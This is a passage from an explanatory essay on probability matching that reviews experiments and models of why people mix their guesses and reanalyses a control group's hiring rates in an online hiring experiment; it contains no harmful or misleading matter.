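Many people don't maximise even after reading a description of the strategy, which suggests that they don't merely fail to think of it. Of the 80 people who read about the strategies and compared them minutes before playing the cups game, 42 maximised. Another 19 named maximising as the better strategy after the game but had not used it consistently, and the remaining 19 did not name it even then (calculated from the published counts).

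People who did not name maximising may have underestimated how well it works. In the online experiments mentioned above, the researchers asked 454 people how many of the ten coins each strategy would find on average. The correct answers are 7 for maximising and 5.8 for matching. People who had recommended matching predicted about six for both, while those who had recommended maximising predicted nearly seven for maximising and a little over five for matching. Matchers were therefore roughly right about their own strategy but underestimated maximising by about one coin.

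A plan of seven greens and three reds has the same totals as the expected outcome, which may make it look more accurate than it is, since the guesses also have to fall on the right pairs. *Understanding repeated simple choices*, a study of how students reason about such bets, also found that almost half of the college students did not come up with strategies, or rank them, according to their expected value. But few of them preferred strict matching, so failing to see that maximising is best does not always lead to matching.

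Misjudging the payoffs can't explain every case of matching. In a third online experiment, some people gave advice, predicted the payoffs and then gave advice again. Among those who first recommended matching, people who ranked the payoffs correctly were more likely to switch to maximising, but most of them still recommended matching.

Such people may want something other than the highest average score. Choosing green every time will almost certainly produce some wrong guesses, so a player hoping for a perfect score may feel that only a mixture could achieve it. As shown earlier, though, all green is the most likely way to get ten out of ten. Others may be bored, or may take more pride in predicting the rarer outcome. Newell and colleagues quote a participant in Goodnow's 1955 study, where the left key paid off 70% of the time, as saying that "the real skill comes in winning on the right."

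People may also mistakenly think the task is to produce a realistic series of rolls, in which case seven greens and three reds would be a sensible answer. Newell and colleagues doubt this, because they paid participants for each correct guess and, in the longer experiment, reminded them of the payment after every ten rolls. They also note that many people endorse matching even when they only judge which strategy is better and make no predictions.

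Some people seem to mix their choices in many situations, including those with no percentage to copy. Agranov and colleagues had people make the same choice twenty times simultaneously, both in games against others and in individual decisions. A sizable share of participants mixed in every type of problem, even when one option was stochastically dominant. Intervention changed the behaviour of only some of those who had mixed when one option was plainly better. Expectation matching could explain why a person mixes at 70–30, but not a general habit of mixing.

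One possible explanation is that people mix their guesses deliberately, as a hedge. *Does correlation matter in probability matching?* describes an experiment designed to distinguish hedging from errors or a taste for variety. In the cups task, a guess of green wins exactly when a guess of red would lose. Making the two bets depend on separate draws shouldn't change how much people mix if they are making random errors, but it should if they are hedging. The results favoured explanations in which the connection between the bets matters. People may therefore be trying to protect themselves against a risk, even though, as the first section showed, mixing guesses doesn't reduce it.

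### When people have to learn the probabilities

Almost all the evidence for expectation matching comes from tasks in which people know the probabilities from the start. Koehler and James think it plausible that people who learn the probabilities by watching outcomes form similar expectations, but they did not test this.

In the light game, a player can match without expecting a particular count of each colour, for example by following Estes's learning rule. Someone who always guesses whichever colour came up last will also say green on about 70% of trials, without knowing the base rate.

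James compared the two kinds of task directly and found that people did much better when they knew the odds than when they had to learn them. If a stated percentage were the main cause of matching, people should have done better without it. Learners have other difficulties, including finding out which outcome is likelier, so the comparison does not rule out that an expected count contributes to matching in either task, but the count can't be the only thing keeping learners from maximising.

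Experiments with distracted participants pose a further problem. If matching is the effortless response, people with less attention to spare should match more. Yet Koehler and James cite one experiment in which a competing mental task reduced matching and another in which it made no difference. They suggest that matching is easy to think of but tiring to do over many trials, because people have to keep track of their past guesses. James found that a memory load made people choose the likelier outcome more often when matching was harder to carry out than maximising. When the two strategies took equal effort, she found preliminary evidence of the opposite effect, as expectation matching predicts.

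The account might also help explain why very young children and several other species often maximise where adults match. They may be unable to turn a probability into an expected count, and so never form the misleading plan. But learning from reward alone could explain why the baboons described earlier maximised.

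## Pattern search, exploration and settings where matching pays

Some psychologists think matching is a side effect of a useful habit, looking for patterns, rather than the mistake in reasoning that expectation matching describes. Experimenters usually don't tell players of the light game how the computer picks the colours, so a player may suspect that the colours follow a rule. Someone who discovered such a rule could be right every time, which a maximiser can't be. The player therefore tries out plausible sequences, such as two greens followed by a red. Any sequence that resembles the results so far must be about 70% green, so a player who guesses this way will say green on about 70% of trials, even if every sequence they try is wrong.

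*The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2017) describes several older experiments that fit this idea. (Apophenia is the tendency to see patterns in random events.) In one from 1951, more than half of the participants believed that the sequence followed a pattern. In Goodnow's 1955 study, people overmatched when she presented the task as gambling, but matched when she told them to "search for a principle." In the final block of a 1969 experiment, every guess was counted as correct. Participants guessed in regular sequences, and several said they had found the pattern.

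### When there is a pattern to find

If matchers are looking for patterns, they should be good at finding real ones. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) tested this in *The smart potential behind probability matching* by having people predict a random sequence in the first half of the task and a patterned one in the second. People who had matched in the random half were more likely to find the pattern.

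Other matchers seemed instead to follow a much simpler rule called "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating a guess that was right and switching after one that was wrong. With two colours, this means guessing whichever colour came up last, which produces matching without any search for patterns. In one of the two experiments, the people who used this rule tended to have low working memory capacity. Gaissmaier and Schooler conclude that matching is a mental shortcut for some people and a potentially smart strategy for others.

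Searching for a pattern can be worthwhile even if most sequences are random. In the 70–30 game, finding a pattern raises a maximiser's accuracy by 30 percentage points, from 70% to 100%, while matching on a random sequence is only 12 points less accurate than maximising. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, point out that the possible gain is larger than the possible loss at every base rate below 100%. By the formulas in the first section, the gain is 1 − p and the loss is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is smaller because 2p − 1 is less than one. If a searcher always found an existing pattern immediately, searching at 70–30 would improve average accuracy whenever the chance of a pattern exceeded about 29% (calculated from the two formulas), and a slower searcher would need a higher chance.

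Feher da Silva and Baldo also simulated the evolution of artificial animals controlled by small neural networks. The animals predicted the digits of a repeating string in which two thirds of the digits were ones, and the best predictors were the most likely to reproduce. They evolved to predict short strings almost perfectly, but when the string was too long for their networks to learn, they evolved to predict a one every time. The researchers then shuffled the digits. Animals that had learned a pattern now matched and were right about 56% of the time, while those that had not learned a pattern still predicted a one every time and were right about 67% of the time. Each animal had evolved with a single string and had never encountered a random sequence, so the simulation shows that learning patterns can lead to matching, but not that human matching arose this way.

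People can also search for a pattern without matching. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, credit Koehler and James with asking why people don't maximise until they have found a pattern. The player's guess doesn't affect which light comes on, so a player can guess green every time and study the sequence just as well. Maximising would even leave more attention for the search.

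### Matching when no pattern could help

Koehler and James designed the marble experiments from the previous section to test whether people match only when a pattern might be useful. In the first, some people watched 40 draws from a bag, 30 green and 10 red, while others learned only the totals. Some people then guessed the colours of 20 more draws one at a time, while others stated only how many times they would guess each colour. People who both received totals and answered in totals had no sequence to study and could not order their guesses.

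Neither change made a reliable difference to how much people matched. Of 102 people, 46 guessed green exactly as often as their own estimate of its share implied, and 14 guessed green every time. In the second experiment, with 121 people, the numbers were 46 and 11. Pattern search therefore can't be the only cause of matching. It could still contribute when people see hundreds of results in order, which nobody did here.

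Experiments with longer sequences provide more direct tests. In 2004, Wolford and colleagues reported that people chose the likelier option more often when they also had to remember the last three numbers shown on the screen. The researchers argued that the memory task used up the mental capacity people needed to search for patterns. Other psychologists have often cited this result, but it came from one experiment with only ten people in each condition.

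In *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, Schulze, James and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 162 students in Australia and Canada. Participants made 500 predictions between two options, one correct 75% of the time and the other 25%, and earned a cent for each correct answer. In the last 100 trials, 18 of the 57 people who only made predictions chose the likelier option at least 95% of the time, as did 17 of the 54 who also had to remember numbers. The average rates of choosing the likelier option did not differ reliably either, and the small difference was in the opposite direction from the original study's. The researchers calculated that the data were 4.3 times as likely if the memory task had no effect as if it had one.

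This result removes a well-known piece of evidence for pattern search but does not refute the idea. The experimenters had told everyone that the sequence was random, so some people may not have been searching for patterns. The result also weakens the objection to expectation matching that was based on experiments with distracted people.

Ellerby and Tunney tried to change people's beliefs about patterns directly. In their first experiment, 120 people each made 420 predictions about two outcomes with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The researchers told half of them that the sequence contained no patterns and, independently, told half of them the probabilities. In the second experiment, 60 people saw only their share of correct guesses after every ten trials, not the individual results.

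Neither the statement about patterns nor hiding the results changed how often people chose the likelier option. However, neither reliably changed how strongly people believed in a pattern, so these were weak tests of how such a belief affects choices. People's own reports are more informative. Their ratings of their belief in a pattern, given at the end on a scale from 1 to 5, did not predict their choices. But people who said they had relied more on strategy than intuition maximised more, as did those who knew the probabilities.

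The statement about patterns did slightly reduce the influence of the previous result. Among people who had to learn the probabilities, the share of choices consistent with win-stay, lose-shift exceeded the share implied by their overall choice rates by 6.2 percentage points without the statement and 3.1 points with it. Those who received the statement may have searched for patterns a little less without choosing the likelier colour more often.

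A rating at the end of the session is also a crude measure, since someone can spend 400 trials looking for a pattern and then decide there wasn't one. *To maximize or randomize?*, an experiment on financial choices, found that people who reported a pattern where none existed mixed their choices more. This is a correlation, and people may have thought of a pattern afterwards to explain why they varied their choices.

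### Groups that maximise and miss the pattern

The same habit that helps people with a random sequence can make them overlook a real pattern. Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell's *Maximizing as satisficing* compared 27 groups of three with 81 people working alone, using a version of Gaissmaier and Schooler's task. In one half of the task, a coloured square appeared at random in one position 67% of the time and in another 33%. In the other half, a sequence of twelve positions repeated 24 times. The participants did not know whether to expect a pattern.

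The groups did as well as the best individuals when the sequence was random. When it had a pattern, they were no more accurate than the average individual, even though three people could have shared the work of finding and remembering the pattern.

Recordings of the discussions suggest that this was because groups that missed the pattern tended to settle for maximising as good enough. In one group, someone said there might be a pattern spanning fifty outcomes but that they could never have worked it out. The researchers call this "satisficing", or accepting an adequate solution instead of looking for the best one. A person who maximises may therefore have understood that the sequence is random, or may have given up on finding a pattern.

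### How learning can produce near-matching

Feher da Silva and colleagues tried to measure how much pattern search contributes compared with other features of learning. Their 84 participants each predicted 300 times whether a ball would appear on the left or right of a screen. The ball appeared on one side 70% of the time. In the last 100 trials, participants chose the more likely side 77% of the time on average.

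The researchers fitted these choices with a model that keeps a score for each side. After every trial, the score of the side where the ball appeared goes up by one. Four further features determine how the scores develop and how they affect choices:

- **Pattern search.** A player who takes the previous outcome into account keeps separate scores for trials that follow a left and trials that follow a right. Taking two previous outcomes into account requires four pairs of scores, and each further outcome doubles the number.
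- **Forgetting.** All scores shrink slightly on every trial.
- **Recency.** When a new result changes a pair of scores, the old scores in that pair shrink further, so recent results count for more.
- **Exploration.** The player usually chooses the side with the higher score but sometimes chooses the other, more often when the scores are close.

If L is the likelier side's lead over the other side, the chance of choosing the likelier side is

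1 / (1 + e^(−sL))

where s is the player's sensitivity to the lead. A low s means a lot of exploration.

For a player who ignores patterns but otherwise has the study's typical values, forgetting and recency together shrink the scores by about 5% per trial. The likelier side gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per trial on the other, so its lead stops growing at about 8 points, where the shrinkage cancels the gain. With s at 0.23, the player then chooses the likelier side about 86% of the time. If the scores didn't shrink, the lead would keep growing and the player would eventually maximise. A player who didn't explore would maximise with any lead at all.

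Looking for patterns makes matters worse because each pair of scores gets fewer updates. A player who takes the last two outcomes into account sees the unlikely side come up twice in a row before only 9% of trials. The lead for those trials averages less than 3 points, so the player chooses the likelier side only about 65% of the time after such a run. (These percentages are calculated from the model and its typical values.)

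The researchers estimated that 85% of participants looked for patterns, nearly all of them using only the last one or two outcomes. They then simulated the experiment again, removing one feature at a time.

| Simulated players | Choices of the likelier side, last 100 trials |
|---|---|
| All features present | 76% |
| No pattern search | 82% |
| No recency | 89% |
| No exploration | 94% |

By this estimate, most people search for patterns, but the search explains only a small part of why they don't maximise. Under the model, at most 15% of participants could have been using win-stay, lose-shift. Gaissmaier and Schooler had classified more than 30% of people as using it in one experiment and more than half in the other.

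These estimates depend heavily on definitions. "Exploration" covers every choice that the other three features can't explain, as Feher da Silva and colleagues acknowledge. If a player suddenly tries a theory unrelated to what they have learned so far, the model counts this as exploration, although most people would call it looking for a pattern. A player who deliberately says "left" three times in ten would also raise the exploration estimate. The researchers also did not manipulate any of the four features, so the table shows the model's predictions, not observations of real people who had stopped exploring.

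Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev gave pattern search a larger role in 2015. They proposed that people compare the current situation with earlier occasions that followed the same long run of outcomes. Such occasions are rare, so people end up relying on very small samples. When the odds are 70–30, someone who goes by the majority of three past outcomes will choose the likelier side 78% of the time. But their model fitted best with runs of fourteen outcomes, and there are 16,384 possible runs of that length, far too many to learn about in the hundred trials people had.

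The participants' early choices may also show slight signs of expectation matching. In the first 100 trials, after the ball appeared on the less likely side, people became more likely to choose the other side for three trials, then less likely to on the fourth. The fourth trial is about when the rarer outcome would be due if it came at regular intervals. The effect had disappeared by the last 100 trials, and the researchers suggest that by then rewards had replaced expectations as the main influence on choices. Searching for patterns three outcomes long would produce the same early effect but would not lead to matching.

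The simulated players never calculate a base rate, but their choices roughly follow it. With the fitted values, the model predicts that after 1,000 trials people will choose the likelier side 65% of the time when its probability is 60%, 85% when it is 80% and 90% when it is 90%. So a choice rate that rises with the base rate and stays close to it does not prove that anyone is trying to match.

### Rewards that accumulate

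In the settings described so far, matching has reduced people's rewards. It need not do so when uncollected rewards accumulate, as food often does in nature. *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2019) gives the example of two areas of forest that produce seven and three items of food a day. A forager can visit only one area a day. The richer area is the better choice on the first day, by seven items to three, and on the second, by seven to six. By the third day, the poorer area has nine items and the richer one has only the seven that have grown since the last visit, so the forager should switch.

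If the forager can take at most ten items a day, the best long-run ratio is exactly 7:3. The forest produces a hundred items every ten days, so the forager can collect them all only by returning with a full load every day. This takes seven trips to the richer area, which produces seventy items, and three to the poorer one, which produces thirty.

Ellerby and Tunney turned this into an experiment with 60 people and 420 trials. One patch of woodland produced a reward with probability 0.49 on each trial and the other with probability 0.21. Uncollected rewards accumulated, but people could take only one per trial. In the ordinary light game, people who relied on strategy had maximised more than those who relied on intuition. In the woodland game, the two groups made more similar choices, as expected if intuition already favours spreading choices.

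Someone who always visited the richer patch would collect 0.49 rewards per trial, compared with 0.70 for someone who emptied both. Any player who visits the richer patch on more than 49% of trials and the poorer one on more than 21% will eventually collect nearly everything, so visiting the richer patch at any rate between 49% and 79% works almost equally well in a long session (calculated from the reward rates). Accumulation is therefore a good reason to visit both patches, but here it gives players little reason to prefer the matching rate of 70% to others in that range.

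Ellerby and Tunney suggest that people may have evolved to spread their choices because this helped them find food, and that they now do the same in games where it doesn't help. Their results are compatible with this, but an experiment on students can't establish how the tendency arose.

### Competition for the same prize

Competition can also make it unwise for everyone to choose the best option. Suppose 100 foragers split between two places that provide 70 and 30 units of food a day, and those at each place share equally. If everyone goes to the richer place, each gets 0.7 units, and the first to leave gets all 30 at the other. Foragers gain by switching until 70 are at the richer place and 30 at the other, where everyone gets one unit. Ecologists call this the ideal free distribution and have observed it, at least approximately, in many species.

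Groups of people playing similar games also come close to it, according to Ellerby and Tunney's review, although they tend to spread out somewhat more evenly than the rewards are distributed. But a group can match without any individual doing so, as with the averages discussed earlier.

Alpern and Broom (2026), in *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)*, apply the same reasoning to a signal of known reliability. Several searchers start from the centre of a star of roads, and a treasure lies at the end of one road. All the searchers have the same satnav, which points to the correct road with probability p and otherwise to a random wrong road. Each searcher chooses a probability q of following it. The first to arrive share the treasure equally. Anyone who takes a wrong road can return and try again, but the satnav keeps pointing the same way.

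A single searcher with only one attempt should follow the satnav whenever it is more reliable than picking a road at random. With many searchers, following it means sharing with more people if it is right. Suppose there are n searchers, where n is large, and the others follow it with probability q. If the satnav is right, about nq people share the treasure, so following it is worth about p/(nq) on average. With only one other road, ignoring the satnav succeeds with probability 1 − p and means sharing with about n(1 − q) people, so it is worth (1 − p)/(n(1 − q)). A searcher has no reason to prefer either when

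p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q)

which is true only when q = p. If the others follow the satnav less often than it is right, a searcher should always follow it, and if they follow it more often, a searcher should never do so. The only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same probability is therefore matching. Extra roads don't change this, because they reduce the chance of guessing the right one and the number of people on it by the same factor.

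For example, with a 70% reliable satnav and 100 searchers, 70 people follow it and 30 don't. Each follower has a 70% chance of getting a seventieth of the treasure, and each of the others has a 30% chance of getting a thirtieth. Either way, a searcher's expected share is a hundredth of the treasure.

Alpern and Broom prove that, with fewer searchers, people should follow the satnav somewhat more often than it is right. For five searchers and four roads, the equilibrium probabilities of following it are 53%, 70% and 78% when its reliability is 50%, 67% and 75%. As the number of searchers grows, the probability eventually falls towards the reliability.

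Matching is rational here only in the sense that no searcher can gain by doing something else if all the others match. It does not make the searchers richer as a group, because they are dividing one treasure. In a large group where all the others match, a searcher who always follows the satnav does just as well as one who matches.

### Which conditions could hold in hiring

Employers often compete for the same people. If every firm recruits from the group with the most good applicants, a firm that looks elsewhere may find good people whom nobody else is trying to hire. But this argument is about how firms divide their recruiting between groups, not what share of each group they should hire. Suppose two equally large groups have base rates of 80% and 60%. If firms spread out in proportion to the number of good applicants, 57% of the recruiting effort (80/140) goes to the first group and 43%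 to the second. A matcher would hire 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. The two rules give the same percentages only when the base rates add to 100%, as 60% and 40% do.

Employers may also need to learn about a group they rarely hire from. In the light game, exploring teaches a player nothing, because the result is visible whatever the guess. But an employer usually finds out how well people work only by hiring them, so it can be worth hiring a few applicants from a group that looks weak in case that impression is wrong. This could explain why an employer hires some people from a group with a base rate of 40%, but not why it turns away 40% of a group with a base rate of 60%, since it learns nothing from the people it rejects. As with Thompson sampling, the need to explore also shrinks as evidence accumulates, so it isn't a reason to match the base rate permanently.

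In some labour markets, a firm that has just hired the best people from a small local pool may have to wait for the pool to refill, which is a reason to recruit elsewhere in the meantime. If the quality of applicants changes over time, recent hires deserve more weight than old ones. Feher da Silva and colleagues make the same point about experience in changeable environments generally.

None of these reasons applies to a one-off task in which people know the base rates, get no feedback and have no rivals. They have no earlier results to search for patterns or to weight by how recent they are. Exploring can't improve a later decision, no reward builds up at the option they don't choose, and nobody shares their reward. The cups task is an example, since nobody lifted a cup until all the guesses were in. Habits from situations where spreading choices was useful might help explain why people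 match in such a task, but they would not make matching a good policy there.

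## A hiring experiment in which hiring rates followed base rates

McLaughlin and Spiess's online hiring game is another task of this kind. If participants' hiring rates still followed the base rates, the reasons for spreading choices in foraging or competitive markets can't justify that pattern.

The experiment was designed to compare algorithms that advise people on whom to hire. McLaughlin and Spiess registered the design and hypotheses in *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task* (2023), a few days before the experiment was due to start. Every hypothesis concerned how well people would do with one algorithm compared with another, and none mentioned matching. The results that bear on matching come from a control group that received no recommendations, which was included to check that unaided people behaved as expected. The paper reporting the results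 first came out in January 2024, and the figures here are from the revision of November 2026.

### How the game worked

Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each played a hiring manager deciding whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. An applicant was either good or bad, depending on the combination of two attributes: the role they had applied for (Engineering, Sales or Communications) and a personality type labelled with a letter from A to E. Of these two attributes, participants saw only the role and the algorithms used only the personality type.

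All the Engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the Sales applicants and 40% of the Communications applicants. At any time, participants could look at a picture of the whole pool that showed which combinations of role and type were good. Before starting, they had to show that they understood the pool by correctly answering three questions about how the two attributes determined whether an applicant was good. About 35% of the 1,675 people who began the survey got at least one question wrong and could not continue.

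Of the 1,083 people who finished the game, 961 received recommendations from one of four algorithms, leaving 122 in the control group. Control participants knew only each applicant's role, so they could not tell one Sales applicant from another.

The 25 applicants appeared once each, one at a time, in random order with the roles mixed together. Participants never found out whether a decision was right, so they learned nothing about later applicants, and the tenth Sales applicant was as likely to be good as the first.

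Participants received $2.04 for about twelve minutes' work, plus a $2 bonus if one decision, picked at random, was correct. The bonus made it best to hire anyone with a better than even chance of being good, and gave people no reason to hedge, since only one decision would count. But the stakes were small. Turning away a Sales applicant lowered a participant's expected bonus by only 1.6 cents (calculated from the base rate and the bonus).

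According to the registered plan, participants would be told to hire an applicant if and only if they thought the chance of the applicant being good was 50% or higher. The paper's description of the game does not include this instruction, so it may not have been part of the final version. If it was, participants read the maximising rule before making any decisions, and it would be hard to argue that those who turned Sales applicants away had never thought of maximising.

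### The pool of applicants

We need the number of applicants for each role to work out what matching predicts for the whole game. We can calculate these numbers from others in the paper.

McLaughlin and Spiess state that a rational person who knows only the roles would be right 76% of the time, which is 19 out of 25 decisions. That person would hire every Engineering and Sales applicant and no Communications applicants. The six mistakes would be the 40% of Sales applicants who are bad and the 40% of Communications applicants who are good, so Sales and Communications must have 15 applicants between them, leaving 10 for Engineering.

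The paper also gives the control group's mistakes for each personality type. These imply that the pool contained three bad applicants of type A, one each of types B and C, none of type D and two of type E, or seven altogether. If S is the number of Sales applicants and C the number of Communications applicants, then

S + C = 15

0.4S + 0.6C = 7

The solution is ten Sales applicants and five Communications applicants. The following arrangement fits these totals and the recommendations the paper lists for each type.

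| Personality type | Engineering | Sales | Communications | Good applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 good | 2 bad | 1 bad | 2 of 5 |
| B | 2 good | 2 good | 1 bad | 4 of 5 |
| C | 2 good | 2 good | 1 bad | 4 of 5 |
| D | 2 good | 2 good | 1 good | 5 of 5 |
| E | 2 good | 2 bad | 1 good | 3 of 5 |
| All types | 10 of 10 good | 6 of 10 good | 2 of 5 good | 18 of 25 |

### Predicted and observed totals

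A matcher hires all ten Engineering applicants, six of the ten from Sales and two of the five from Communications. That is 18 hires, a hiring rate of 72%. The matcher is right about everyone in Engineering and, by the formula in the first section, about 52% of the applicants for each of the other two roles:

(10 + 0.52 × 10 + 0.52 × 5) / 25 = 17.8 / 25 = 71.2%

A maximiser hires 20 people, or 80%, and is right 76% of the time. The table compares these predictions with the control group's results and with two cruder policies. Every row except the last is calculated from the pool.

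| Policy | Hiring rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 80% | 76% |
| Matching | 72% | 71.2% |
| Hiring Engineering applicants and tossing a coin for the rest | 70% | 70% |
| Hiring everyone | 100% | 72% |
| Control group | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The control group was clearly not maximising. Its hiring rate is about twelve standard errors below the maximiser's, and its accuracy is about nine below. The standard error, which measures how much a result might vary by chance between samples, is 1.1 percentage points for the hiring rate and 0.7 for accuracy. On average, participants would have done slightly better by hiring all 25 applicants without looking at the roles.

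Matching comes closer but doesn't fit exactly either. The observed hiring rate is between four and five standard errors below the prediction, and accuracy is more than two standard errors below. The totals are slightly closer to those of someone who hires the engineers and tosses a coin for everyone else. We have to look at each role separately to tell whether people responded to the difference between Sales and Communications.

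### Hiring rates by role

McLaughlin and Spiess charted how often people hired applicants with each combination of role and personality type. While explaining why some algorithms worked better than others, they remark in passing that unassisted decisions "mostly match the average quality of candidates", and that this would be in line with a probability-matching model. They did not formally test the matching model or compare it with another explanation.

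The hiring rates behind the remark can be recovered approximately from the figures on mistakes. For each personality type, the paper reports what share of the applicants whom the control group hired were bad, and what share of those it turned away were good. (The caption describes the first of these as the share who were good, but this must be a slip, because the figure for type D, which has no bad applicants, is zero.)

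The only bad applicant of type B is the one for Communications, so that applicant's hiring rate can be calculated from the type B results. Control participants hired 68% of type B applicants, and 7% of those hires were bad. Each participant saw five type B applicants, so the average number hired was 5 × 0.68 = 3.4, of whom 3.4 × 0.07 = 0.24 were bad. Control participants therefore hired the bad Communications applicant about 24% of the time.

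Type A gives the other two rates. Of the type A applicants whom participants hired, 43% were bad, and of those they turned away, 6% were good, which means 94% were bad. Since three of the five are bad, the share hired, h, must satisfy

0.43h + 0.94(1 − h) = 0.6

This makes h two thirds, or about 3.33 hires per participant. Of these, 57%, or 1.9, were good. The two engineers were the only good type A applicants, so the hiring rate for Engineering was 1.9 / 2 = 95%. The remaining 1.43 hires came from two Sales applicants and one Communications applicant. Subtracting 0.24 for Communications leaves 1.19 hires from the two Sales applicants, a rate of about 60%.

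| Role | Base rate | Maximising | Control group (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Sales | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Communications | 40% | 0% | 24% |

These rates are calculated from rounded figures, so those for Sales and Communications could be off by two or three points. The figures for type C, for example, give 26% for Communications. But the three rates imply an overall hiring rate of 66.8% and an accuracy of 69.8%, close to the published 67.0% and 69.5%. They also imply that 36% of type E hires were bad, which matches the published figure.

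The three hiring rates are in the same order as the base rates, and the rate for Sales fits matching very closely. For Communications, participants hired only about 1.2 of five applicants, while matching predicts two. This gap of about 16 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of the average would be only about four points even if every participant had hired either all five Communications applicants or none, which would make the average as unreliable as possible.

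Carelessness can't explain the gap either. People rejected 5% of Engineering applicants, which must reflect some kind of error because those applicants were certain to be good. If people tossed a coin on one decision in ten and otherwise matched the base rates, they would hire 95% of Engineering applicants, as observed, and 59% of Sales applicants. But they would hire 41% of Communications applicants, because coin tossing moves every rate towards one half.

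### Sales and Communications as mirror images

Hiring is right 60% of the time for Sales, and not hiring is right 60% of the time for Communications, so a matcher would give the better answer 60% of the time for both. The control group gave the better answer 60% of the time for Sales and 76% of the time for Communications. By the definition used in the light game, the group matched on Sales and overmatched on Communications.

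The exact fit for Sales may be a coincidence. Averaged over the two roles, people gave the better answer 68% of the time. If they had done so for each role, they would have hired 68% of Sales applicants and 32% of Communications applicants. A general reluctance to hire that lowered both rates by eight points would produce the 60% and 24% calculated above. On this reading, people overmatched for both roles, and their reluctance to hire happened to bring the Sales rate back to the base rate. The control group's results don't show that this happened, but it would explain both hiring rates, whereas matching explains only the Sales rate.

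It is unclear why people were reluctant, since both kinds of mistake affected the bonus equally. Some may have felt that a bad hire was worse anyway, as it often is for a real employer. Or the engineers may have made everyone else look weak. Radbruch and Schiprowski found a similar effect in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, a study of high-stakes admission and hiring interviews in which candidates were assigned to evaluators almost at random. Evaluators rated a candidate lower when their other candidates were better, and the previous candidate mattered most. In the hiring game, two applicants in five were certain to be good, so participants often judged a doubtful applicant right after an ideal one. But participants could read the odds off a picture, whereas the interviewers had to form an opinion of each person.

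The design also can't separate the base rate from other differences between the roles. Every participant saw a 60% rate for Sales and a 40% rate for Communications, with twice as many applicants for Sales. If some people consider communications staff less essential, or take less care over a small group, that would affect the 24% figure too. Swapping the role labels for half of the participants would have shown whether the role itself mattered.

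### What individual participants may have done

As in the light game, an average hiring rate of 60% for Sales doesn't show that individuals matched. The average would also be 60% if 60% of participants hired every Sales applicant and the other 40% hired none.

The paper doesn't report how many applicants each participant hired, but we can estimate how much hiring rates varied from the standard error. For an average over independent people, the standard error is roughly the standard deviation between people divided by the square root of their number. With 122 people and a standard error of 1.1 points, the standard deviation of individual hiring rates must have been about 12 points, or three applicants out of 25. Different ways of producing the same average hiring rate would lead to different spreads.

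| How people treat the ten Sales applicants | Spread in overall hiring rates |
|---|---|
| Everyone hires exactly six | 5 points |
| Everyone hires each applicant with a 60% chance | 8 points |
| 60% of people hire all ten and 40% hire none | 20 points |
| Control group | 12 points |

The first three spreads are calculated assuming that everyone has a 95% chance of hiring each Engineering applicant and a 24% chance of hiring each Communications applicant. The all-or-nothing population varies far too much to match the observed spread, unless the people who rejected every Sales applicant made up for it by hiring many more from the other roles, which would be a strange way to play. The two all-matcher populations vary too little, so participants probably differed in policy as well as luck.

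The mixture of maximisers and coin tossers described earlier can't explain the results either. About half of the group would have to be maximisers to bring the hiring rate for Communications down to 24%, but then the group would hire about three quarters of the Sales applicants.

A mixture of three kinds of people could produce the control group's average hiring rates without anyone probability matching. Suppose everyone hires nearly all the engineers, and that 36% of people maximise, 48% toss a coin for each of the other applicants, and 16% play safe by hiring nobody whose quality is in doubt. Sales hiring is then 36% + 24% = 60%, and Communications hiring is 24%, both in line with the control group. Individual hiring rates would vary by about 15 points, somewhat more than they did in the experiment. If half of the participants belonged to this population and the other half chose at random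 at the average rates for each role, the spread would be about 12 points, as observed. All of these figures are calculations. Many other mixtures would fit equally well, and we can't determine from the published averages which is right.

Each participant's number of Sales hires would considerably narrow down which strategy they used. Maximisers would hire all ten, or nine if they slipped once, and cautious players would hire none. Coin tossers would mostly hire between three and seven, which overlaps with the range for matchers, so the counts would leave some people unclassified.

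### The displayed pool as a possible quota

The picture of the pool may have encouraged matching. It showed ten Sales applicants, six of them good, and participants knew they would see exactly these people. Someone trying to find the six good ones might have hired six and then stopped. This would be expectation matching with an even more tempting target than in the cups task, because the number of good applicants was certain, while the number of greens could have been six or eight.

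Filling the quota doesn't help, because the participant can't tell which six applicants are good. Like any other matcher, the participant can expect to be right about only 52% of the Sales applicants.

The results and the design both suggest that quotas don't fully explain the hiring rates. Participants trying to hire as many people as there were good applicants would have hired two from Communications, but the average was little more than one. A quota is also hard to keep when the roles come up in random order, because participants have to remember how many people they have hired for each. Koehler and James found far less exact matching when people played a series of different games than when they repeated one game. A sequence that switches among three roles falls somewhere between those two conditions.

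The order of each person's decisions would be a better test. A participant with a quota of six must turn away every Sales applicant after the sixth hire, so hiring rates would fall towards the end of the game for people who had hired freely at the start. Someone who matches by making a fresh random choice each time would show no decline. But a decline would not prove that people were copying the base rate. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that an interviewer's successive votes were negatively correlated, so a favourable vote tended to be followed by an unfavourable one. They attribute this to interviewers comparing each candidate with the previous one.

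The quota could be removed by having the computer draw each applicant independently and telling participants only that a Sales applicant has a 60% chance of being good. There would then be no fixed number of good applicants to find, but the best policy would be the same. If people still hired 60% of Sales applicants, a wish to hire exactly the right number could not explain it.

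## Other models that predict the same hiring rates

The rates calculated above from the published error figures show that the control group in the hiring game hired about 95% of Engineering applicants, 60% of Sales applicants and 24% of Communications applicants. Matching predicts hiring rates that rise with the base rate, but so does almost any model in which people are more likely to hire when hiring is more likely to be right. People might behave this way because they make mistakes, because different people follow different rules, or because they like to vary their choices.

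### Noisy choice

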